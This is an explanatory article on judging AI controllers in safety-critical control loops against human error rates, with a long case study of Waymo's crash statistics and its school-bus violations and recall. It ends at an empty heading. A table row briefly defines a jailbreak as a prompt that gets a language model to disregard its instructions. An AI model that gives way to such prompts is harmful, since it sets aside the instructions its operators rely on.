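# Error-Prone AI in Safety-Critical Control Loops and the Standard of Human Error

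## Control loops, failure rates and three ways to set a standard

A control loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that directly changes the state of a vehicle, plant or patient in real time. A driver keeping a car in its lane is part of one, as is a refinery operator. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Many such systems depend on people. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of AI in Detecting and Mitigating Human Errors*, cite estimates that human error contributes, directly or indirectly, to 70–90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants, though the figure depends on the definition of error.

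Designers of control loops have long assumed that the human operator will sometimes fail, so they add alarms, interlocks and second checks. Machine-learning models, which get their behaviour from training data instead of rules written by an engineer, now do some of the same work, and they sometimes fail too. A loop designed to tolerate human errors may not tolerate a model's errors. It is also unclear what "as good as a human" should mean where the human was never the only safeguard. Discussing these problems requires some terms from reliability engineering, most of which can be illustrated with a single tank of liquid.

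### One tank, three layers

In a simple control loop, a pump fills a tank and a valve drains it. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the reading with the desired level and moves the valve to shrink the difference, and then the sensor measures again. The controller is usually a PID controller, which uses a short formula to set the valve from the current difference, its running total and its rate of change.

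Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, extends this loop to a whole nuclear plant. The innermost layer is automatic control, such as the tank controller. Around it is a separate safety loop that shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. The human operators, in the control room and in the field, form the outermost layer. Bye counts all three layers as part of the control loop because they can change the state of the plant in real time. Maintenance planning and incident reviews fall outside it, though a botched repair can leave a hidden weakness that surfaces later.

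A machine-learning controller has already run the innermost layer. Bye describes a case from the chemical industry, presented at a US nuclear regulator's conference in 2024, in which engineers trained a model to hold a tank's level because a PID controller would not work there, and the trained model worked perfectly. Bye thinks that for a nuclear plant to accept such a controller, engineers would first have to limit it to a few inputs and outputs, so that they could test it for exactly the job it will do. They would then need a backup for when it fails.

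At the tank, that backup is a second sensor near the rim, wired to a valve that cuts off the inflow. It is a fallback, meaning an action, system or person that takes over when the main component fails or reaches its limits. Its wiring has to be separate because of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components or people fail together. Sludge that clogs the controller's sensor may also clog the backup sensor. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety rules for process plants, requires designers to look for such links between layers (IEC, 2003). Bye sees little room for AI inside the safety loop at present, since the nuclear industry has been wary of putting even ordinary digital electronics there.

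Human operators are a fallback with their own failure rate. They watch the alarms, work out what has happened and can act by hand. An AI adviser might filter the alarms or propose a diagnosis, which introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, without enough checking. Bye wants people to keep oversight of any AI in the loop, but doubts whether someone who has only monitored for a long time can still step in. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, more bluntly warns companies that assess their own risks not to treat operators as superhuman, or assume that someone will always be present, notice the problem and do the right thing at once.

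### Failures per hour and failures per demand

The tank controller works all the time, so its natural measure is dangerous failures per hour. The high-level cutoff may sit idle for years, so the measure that matters is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function does not work when it is needed. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the household smoke alarm as an example. The alarm senses constantly, but nobody expects a fire more than once a year, and people press the test button monthly to catch a fault that would otherwise stay hidden until the fire.

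Engineers sort protective functions into four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function may fail on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 function may fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the range is 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1 and 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ at level 4.

Both measures apply to the tank. IEC requires an analyst to assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. At that rate, if the owner will tolerate one overflow in a thousand years, the cutoff may fail on no more than about 1 demand in 88.

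Human error probability, the estimated chance that a person gets a given task wrong, is also expressed per opportunity, and analysts have several methods for estimating it. Quoting a figure without its unit can mislead badly. Bye contrasts nuclear process control, where failure rates have to be around 10⁻⁶, with AI engineers who are content with 94% correct answers. That gap is huge on any reading, but its practical effect depends on how often the model acts. At 94%, a model that answers one question a year is wrong about once in seventeen years, while a model that sets a valve every second is wrong more than 200 times an hour.

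### Which kind of fault a trained model has

Valve springs weaken with age, and although nobody can tell when a particular spring will break, the rate across thousands of springs is steady enough to predict. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. A sensor mounted too low, by contrast, fails systematically, misreading every time the liquid reaches a certain height until someone moves it. The IEC calls a failure systematic when it follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, procedures or the like can remove. According to the IEC, such failures cannot be given a statistical rate because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them.

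A trained model's errors are of the systematic kind, at least once training has stopped. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, spells out why. A frozen model is a fixed function, so an identical input always produces an identical output, right or wrong. Its probability of failure is then a sum over inputs:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and P(x) is how often x occurs. The only randomness is in P(x), which describes the world the model runs in. Suppose the tank's model reads the level from a camera and fails whenever foam covers the surface. The same model looks excellent at a plant where foam forms once a year and is useless at one where it forms daily.

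A failure rate measured at one site therefore applies to another only if the inputs are alike. Asking the model again doesn't help while the foam is still there. A company that installs the same model on forty tanks also installs the same fault on all of them, and Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that a copied systematic fault becomes a common-cause failure when the triggering conditions are similar. But unlike a tired operator's mistakes, a systematic fault that someone properly corrects should in theory never recur.

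Specialists disagree about how far to push this. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods built on random part failures are the wrong tool for machine learning, because they do not uncover the design problems behind the failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes nearly the opposite line, that all machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and so subject to random error. Lundteigen and Rausand leave a door open between them: if the triggering condition arrives at random, one can argue that the failure does too. Pai's formula is a precise version of that compromise, and it seems the most useful of these positions for a frozen model. It does mean that any quoted failure rate is only as good as somebody's knowledge of the inputs. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly by chance, so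 for them some real randomness comes on top.)

### Human errors and their nearest relatives

HSE divides human failure into errors, which are unintended, and violations, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule. An error can be a slip, which is an action not carried out as planned; a lapse, which is a forgotten step; or a mistake, which is a wrong judgement that the person believes to be right. Gursel and colleagues trace the scheme to an older split between slips and mistakes, to which a later author added lapses.

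| Human failure | At the tank | Nearest model error | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The operator means to close the inlet and presses the button beside it | A wrong output on a kind of input that the model usually handles | Wandering attention plays no part, and a frozen model repeats the error on the same input |
| Lapse | The operator forgets to reopen the drain after cleaning | A language model loses a fact from the middle of a long shift log | A controller that reads only the current level has nothing to forget |
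| Mistake | The operator takes a working cutoff for a faulty one | The model applies a learned pattern to a situation that its training did not cover | A person often knows when they are guessing, and a model may give no sign |
| Violation | The operator bypasses the cutoff to finish on time | None for a level controller or an image classifier; for a language model, a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets it to disregard its instructions | In a jailbreak the motive belongs to the person who wrote the prompt |

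The same action can be a mistake or a violation, depending on what the person knows and intends. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres but sees the flow stop at 3,400. The overfill protection has tripped, but to the driver the cause could be a partly full compartment, a faulty probe or a dead pump. If he overrides the protection, the liquid will spill whatever his reason, but the override is a mistake if he wrongly believes the probe is faulty and a violation if he knows it works and wants to save time.

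Of the four, the mistake is most like an error a model makes. HSE observes that people in an unfamiliar situation fall back on rules they remember from similar ones, which may not fit, and a model that generalises badly does much the same. The two differ in their warning signs. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue and often come with an "I don't know". The language models it described in January 2025 made errors scattered across topics and sounded equally sure throughout. Safeguards such as rotating casino dealers or counting surgical instruments rely on these human patterns. For models, the paper suggests other safeguards, such as asking the same question many times in different words, which a person would not tolerate.

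Errors can be both "systematic" and "scattered", because an error that depends strictly on the input can still look random to someone who cannot tell which inputs cause it.

Human error isn't purely random either. HSE ties it to performance influencing factors, such as time pressure, noise, workload and badly designed displays. Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce a classification from an ISO technical report that counts omissions in routine work as random failures, and poor training or faulty procedures as systematic ones. A bad procedure can therefore mislead every operator on the site, much as a bad model can fail on every tank. Unlike copies of a model, though, operators differ in experience and habit.

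### Three standards for the same tank

Now let an AI controller take over the tank. There are at least three ways to decide whether it is good enough.

One way is to use a human benchmark, a measured rate of human failure under comparable conditions against which an AI system is judged. Say operators used to fill the tank by hand and overfilled it once in 2,000 fills. The AI passes if it does no worse with the same liquids, sensors and backup cutoff. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 fills without an overfill. This approach is appealing because people don't have to agree on an acceptable level of risk, only that things should not get worse. It works less well when the human figure is poorly supported, and HSE lists precise human failure probabilities with no documented source among the common faults of risk assessments. Equal totals can also hide a change in pattern.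 Occasional overfills by forty different operators are easier to manage than forty overfills by one model on the same morning because the liquid is foaming.

Another standard is a fixed failure target, a maximum failure rate that applies whether a human or a machine performs the function. The owner's limit of one overflow in a thousand years would apply even if operators had never come close to meeting it. Bye defends this approach for nuclear plants, arguing that safety requirements should not change because the technology has. Whether anyone can show that an AI meets the target depends heavily on the AI's role in the system. If it provides the logic for the high-level cutoff, it is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 88, and about 260 realistic demands in a row without a failure would be decent evidence that it meets that limit. If it is the only safeguard against an overflow, it would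 need roughly 3,000 years of operation without one, or a year on 3,000 tanks in matching conditions. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) note in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that researchers showed in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that the most critical software needs.

Pai works through such a target for a neural network that spots No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns a distracted crew. The safety analysis allows 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system takes twelve images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The network can therefore miss the sign in as many as 10% of single images and the system still meets its target, though Pai calculates that testing the network closely enough takes over 26,000 independent images. The 10% figure assumes that misses are independent across the twelve images.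 Pai defends this assumption, but systematic faults make it doubtful. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case all twelve fail together, and the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

The remaining option is to give the AI no safety credit, which is the risk reduction that a safety analysis attributes to a component or person. The AI runs the tank, the analysis assumes that it will fail, and the safety claim depends entirely on the cutoff. Ordinary controllers are already treated in a similar way. Besides the floor of 10⁻⁵ per hour, IEC caps the credit for a conventional control system at a risk reduction of less than ten, however well it performs. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, likewise distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI-controlled equipment that a non-AI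 function protects. Winther and Fredriksen think engineers overlook the second arrangement too often. They argue that with an independent safety function in place, an AI error shuts down the plant and interrupts production, which makes it a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

That is mostly right, but the AI's error rate still affects how often the tank overflows. The cutoff, which fails on 1 demand in 88, was good enough for a controller that needed it once in eleven years. If the AI drives the level up to the cutoff every month, the tank overflows about every seven years. IEC therefore tells plants to check how often demands actually occur in operation. Winther and Fredriksen's design keeps the old controller in place, with a monitor that can return control of the tank to it before the cutoff has to act.

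Where no separate cutoff exists, the alternative is runtime assurance, a design in which a simple trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted backup before a safety limit is crossed. The safety claim then depends on both the monitor and the backup, and the design works only if the process changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

Closing the inlet makes a tank safe. IEC notes that some processes have a safe state only while something keeps controlling them. An aircraft in flight is one such process, so whatever takes over from a failed controller must be able to fly the aircraft.

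## Waymo's robotaxis measured against human drivers

Unlike an aircraft, a car can usually stop when something goes wrong, although a car stopped in a live lane is also a hazard. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Its software handles sensing, decisions and steering with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles this way, making it the most extensive public test so far of a human benchmark.

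### Three counts of the same fleet

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the first of three main comparisons, came from a Waymo team and covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The team took data on Waymo's crashes from reports that operators of automated cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from state police records. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87–99%). Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types the team studied.

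The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made the same comparison from outside the company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 records filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened on private property, involved manual driving or weren't really crashes left 736. The researchers then read each account and judged whether a "reasonable person" would have reported the incident to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver aboard.

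Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of roughly 60–75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. No such figure exists for Waymo's rivals, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

Waymo's own latest tally, updated in September 2026 to cover all 271.3 million miles, shows rates 82% below the human benchmark for both crashes with any injury and airbag crashes, and 95% below it for crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious ones instead of 58. The injury figure has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. It was also 82% at Waymo's previous year-end count of 170.7 million miles and in the update Waymo (2026) published in June.

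The serious-injury figure needs more caution. The count was already 3 at the end of 2025, and the fleet then drove another 100 million miles with no recorded increase. But Waymo classes a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the count may not yet include some serious injuries from the latest months.

Rear-end crashes have fallen least. Waymo counts 88 with injuries against an expected 169, compared with 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404. In the IIHS sample, other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. Good driving can only partly prevent being hit from behind. Police findings are consistent with this pattern. Boing Boing (2025) reports that in 71 police-documented Waymo crashes counted by the broadcaster Arizona's Family, officers blamed the Waymo 13% of the time.

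### How the benchmark moves the result

A figure such as 4.06 crashes per million miles depends on several choices about what to count, and one of them can reverse the result.

The comparison also depends on how minor a collision can be and still count as a crash. Until June 2025, NHTSA made robotaxi companies report any physical contact. Human drivers have to report damage to the police only above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona, and many don't report it even then. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 they felt sure about would have given a rate of 0.5, or 88% lower. To be conservative, they added 39 doubtful cases to the 25, for a total of 64 crashes and a rate 68% lower than the human one.

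Other sources use different thresholds for what counts as a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and reports rates from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across the human and automated fleets. Comparing any of these rates with a police-reported rate of about 4 would be meaningless.

Under-reporting of human crashes is a separate problem, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo corrects for this by multiplying the human benchmark by about 1.47. Without the correction, its 82% advantage in injury crashes would be about 74%. The IIHS study left the human figures unchanged and reduced Waymo's crash count instead, for example by excluding cases in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. The two methods give similar results, 82%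 and 81%, and this agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

The table compares the two sources by city. The first two columns of rates come from the IIHS study, with data through the end of 2024, and the last comes from Waymo, with data through June 2026. All rates are per million miles, with the rate for Waymo's cars listed first.

| City | Police-reportable crashes | Injury crashes, IIHS method | Injury crashes, Waymo method |
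|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 against 4.63 | 0.25 against 1.33 | 0.56 against 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 against 2.40 | 0.31 against 1.27 | 0.67 against 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 against 4.01 | 0.39 against 1.73 | 0.86 against 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 against 3.48 | 0 against 1.42 | 0.52 against 3.25 |

San Francisco is an outlier because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is five times the IIHS benchmark. The difference comes mainly from the choice of roads. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights human crash rates by where its own cars drive, mostly in the dense city. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the remaining difference. Waymo's crash rate is lower than both benchmarks, by 76% on one and 90% on the other.

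For all police-reportable crashes, though, Waymo's lead over human drivers in San Francisco shrinks to 35%. The police data are probably part of the reason. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it stopped showing police-reported rates on its website because California's records systematically miss crashes with only property damage. Waymo has an interest in dropping an unflattering measure, but Streetsblog USA (2026), which does not promote the car industry, also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35%.

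Comparing two crash rates can mislead if one counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. A police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so the country has 1.9 such crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company's reports count its own vehicles, so the comparable national rate is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

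Empty cars make Waymo's safety record look somewhat better than it is. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes are down by about as much as injury crashes. Empty driving matters more if robotaxis add traffic. At an injury crash rate 82% below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced before total injury crashes rose.

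Researchers cannot yet adjust for some remaining differences. Human mileage data do not distinguish night from day, the cities get hardly any snow, and the benchmarks leave out freeways because Waymo had driven so little on them. Waymo also pools every software release into one average. Each release is, strictly speaking, a new driver, so an average from earlier releases is only indirect evidence about it.

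### Deaths and the arithmetic of rare events

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to nearly four times the human rate. Human drivers cover billions of miles, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from how few crashes the robotaxis have had. Comparisons of deaths are much more uncertain for the same reason.

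Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, set out the arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in M miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λM)

To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below the human one, its clean record has to be so long that a fleet at the human rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

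M = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet now covers 16 or 17 million miles a month. By the end of June 2026 it was within four million miles of the target, but its record is no longer free of deaths.

In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. In August 2026 a driver in Dallas hit a man, throwing him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Reyes Law, a Texas firm that represents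 crash victims, counts these three crashes through August 2026 and finds nothing in the records establishing that a Waymo caused a death.

That may be the most important fact about them, but it cannot simply be used to strike them from the count. The human benchmark includes every driver in a fatal crash, blameless or not, so the Waymo side has to as well. Each death then raises the mileage required:

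| Deaths on the record | Miles needed to beat 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |
| 4 | 840 million | 416 million |

The second column of mileages uses a better-matched benchmark. RAND's rate counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways. The IIHS data count 4,895 vehicle involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 6 involvements in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 2, excluding the Dallas death, which came later and in a city outside the tally. If Waymo's underlying rate were the same as the human rate, chance would produce 2 or fewer involvements about 6% of the time,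 just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Waymo does not claim a result on deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven enough miles. At its current pace, the fleet would have reached about 350 million miles by the end of November 2026, roughly the mileage needed to draw a conclusion with three deaths. But on 16 November, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). A fourth death would raise the mileage needed by more than 60 million. Since a single crash could reverse any conclusion about deaths, the evidence on serious injuries, 3 against 58, is much stronger for now.

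### Which human?

All of these figures compare Waymo with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, texting or asleep. Waymo chose this benchmark to measure how its cars change the status quo on the roads. Teoh and colleagues value it for being quick and easy to use, but add that beating the average does not make a robotaxi "safe", because the benchmark reflects how people drive and gives little indication of how well they could. Streetsblog USA considers the human standard far too low.

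A sober driver who is watching the road would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo has a computer model of such a driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The model can be tested in reconstructed crashes, but it has no crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. In 2022, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes with either the model or Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to react. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software 75%. That is a much narrower lead than 82%, though it comes from a small set of simulated emergencies and leaves out the dangerous situations that a careful driver never gets into.

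A rough calculation suggests that Waymo would still have a lower injury-crash rate than humans under a stricter benchmark. If impaired, distracted and reckless drivers accounted for half of the human injury crashes and almost none of the miles, excluding them would cut the benchmark from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 1.9. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower. In insurance data covering 25 million Waymo miles, its rate of property-damage claims was 88% below that of the general population and 86% below that of people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

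Lawmakers have mostly avoided using the average driver as the standard for automated cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from criminal law, which makes it an offence to drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver, a standard real drivers often don't meet. The Act also aims to make the roads safer overall with the cars than without them. A fleet that is safer than the average driver could meet this second aim but not the first.

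UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, forbids the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance on what counts as preventable includes a numerical model of a careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at 0.774 g. The system must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. This is close to a fixed failure target, with the human model used only to set the level. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation and sent it forward for a vote that June. The draft relies more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether a new release may go on the road, and says it uses its crash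 statistics to check that process, not to define "safe enough".

People tend to want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. In a Chinese survey reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo would meet that threshold on its own injury figures, which work out to 5.6 times as safe, but not on the IIHS count of police-reportable crashes, which works out to about 3.2 times. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced some of the demand for extra safety to most people's belief that they drive better than average. People who overestimate their own driving will see a car that only matches the average driver as a step down. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins,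 head of the association of state highway safety offices, complains that the public has expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

### Good averages and negligent acts

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than the average human driver, and compared this with waiting until they are much safer. Early release usually saved more lives. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* cites RAND's estimate that releasing cars that are initially 10% safer would prevent about 600,000 American deaths over 35 years.

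The 10% improvement cannot account for most of the lives saved in that estimate. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so making every car in the country 10% safer overnight would save about 140,000 lives over 35 years. The rest comes from assuming that the cars keep improving once they are on the road. That is a reasonable assumption about software, but it also requires the public to tolerate the early deaths. Teoh and colleagues point to two crashes that were enough to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

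In a 2015 NHTSA summary of 5,470 crashes, investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver 94% of the time. Advocates of automation often cite this as proof that human error causes 94% of crashes, and imply that removing the driver would prevent them all. But a critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, and NHTSA stated that it should not be read as the cause or as an assignment of fault. A driver who brakes too late at a badly lit junction counts towards the 94%, even if the lighting contributed. Automated cars also don't avoid every error that people make. In 2020, IIHS researchers estimated that cars which only saw better than people and never got drunk or sleepy would prevent about a third of crashes. To prevent most of the others, cars would also have to drive more slowly and leave more room. Waymo's measured crash reductions are much larger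 than a third, and they are a stronger argument for automation than the 94% figure.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, does not think any average can settle whether robotaxis are safe enough. He and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. No court excuses running a red light because the driver has a good twenty-year record, and Koopman thinks a company should not be able to offset a negligent act against crashes that its other cars avoided. He also objects to averages that hide a shift of risk, such as from passengers to pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such shift so far, with injury crashes involving pedestrians down 93%.

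The objection has more force for software than it would for people, because every car running the same release has the same faults. Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses are an example. Still, a regulator can apply both the average and the duty of care. It can let a fleet operate because it reduces injuries overall, and also make the company pay for and fix any driving that would count as negligent in a person. The two standards conflict when a fleet saves many lives but has a dangerous fault nobody can fix, and Waymo's record doesn't yet contain such a case.

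One crash shows how much the comparison depends on which human driver is the standard. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA (2026) still opened an investigation, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, into whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time. Waymo's comparison is with a human who was also driving at 17 miles an hour. A careful driver might have been doing 10 past a row of double-parked cars outside a school, and with a one-second reaction time would have stopped in about half the distance needed at 17.

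## Waymo's school-bus errors and its remote human helpers

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the driver's side. While these are in use, traffic behind the bus must stop and wait because children may be crossing. On an undivided road, oncoming traffic must do the same. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta was filmed breaking this rule. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side.

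NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a report of a single incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been others. More turned up in Austin, Texas, where school buses have cameras that record any vehicle passing the stop arm. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the Atlanta case prompted the school district to review its footage, and the district's police found violations that no bus driver had reported. By 20 November they had found 19 since the start of term in August, or about one and a half a week.

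### The fix and the violations after it

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

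Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix before its next regular update, and it installed the corrected software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles but did not change how they drove, because they all already had the corrected software.

Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according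 to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because the cars involved may not have had the software yet. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the software then.

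The later violations can't be excused this way. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed the test. By mid-January the total was 24.

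That makes five violations in about six weeks of term, compared with 19 in the first 13 weeks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the fix removed one cause and left at least one more. Waymo's own figures also suggest more than one cause. It told NHTSA of 12 citations linked to the faulty release, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. Some of those seven may never have led to a citation, but the Austin violations began in the first weeks of term, before most of the fleet had the release that Waymo blamed.

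On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 vehicles. It will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA's total is confidential. The Austin school district's published count was 19 before that date and, by mid-January, five after it, so NHTSA must be including incidents missing from the district's count or leaving out some that are in it.

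In a reply quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That would be a real change, since even last winter's lower rate would have produced about 16 violations in Austin over the roughly 20 weeks its schools had been open since then. But citations depend on somebody recording the violation, and few places have as many cameras on their buses as Austin.

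A recall query can lead to a second recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, has had its own inquiry open since 23 January 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the school-bus incidents.

### A stopped car and a wrong answer

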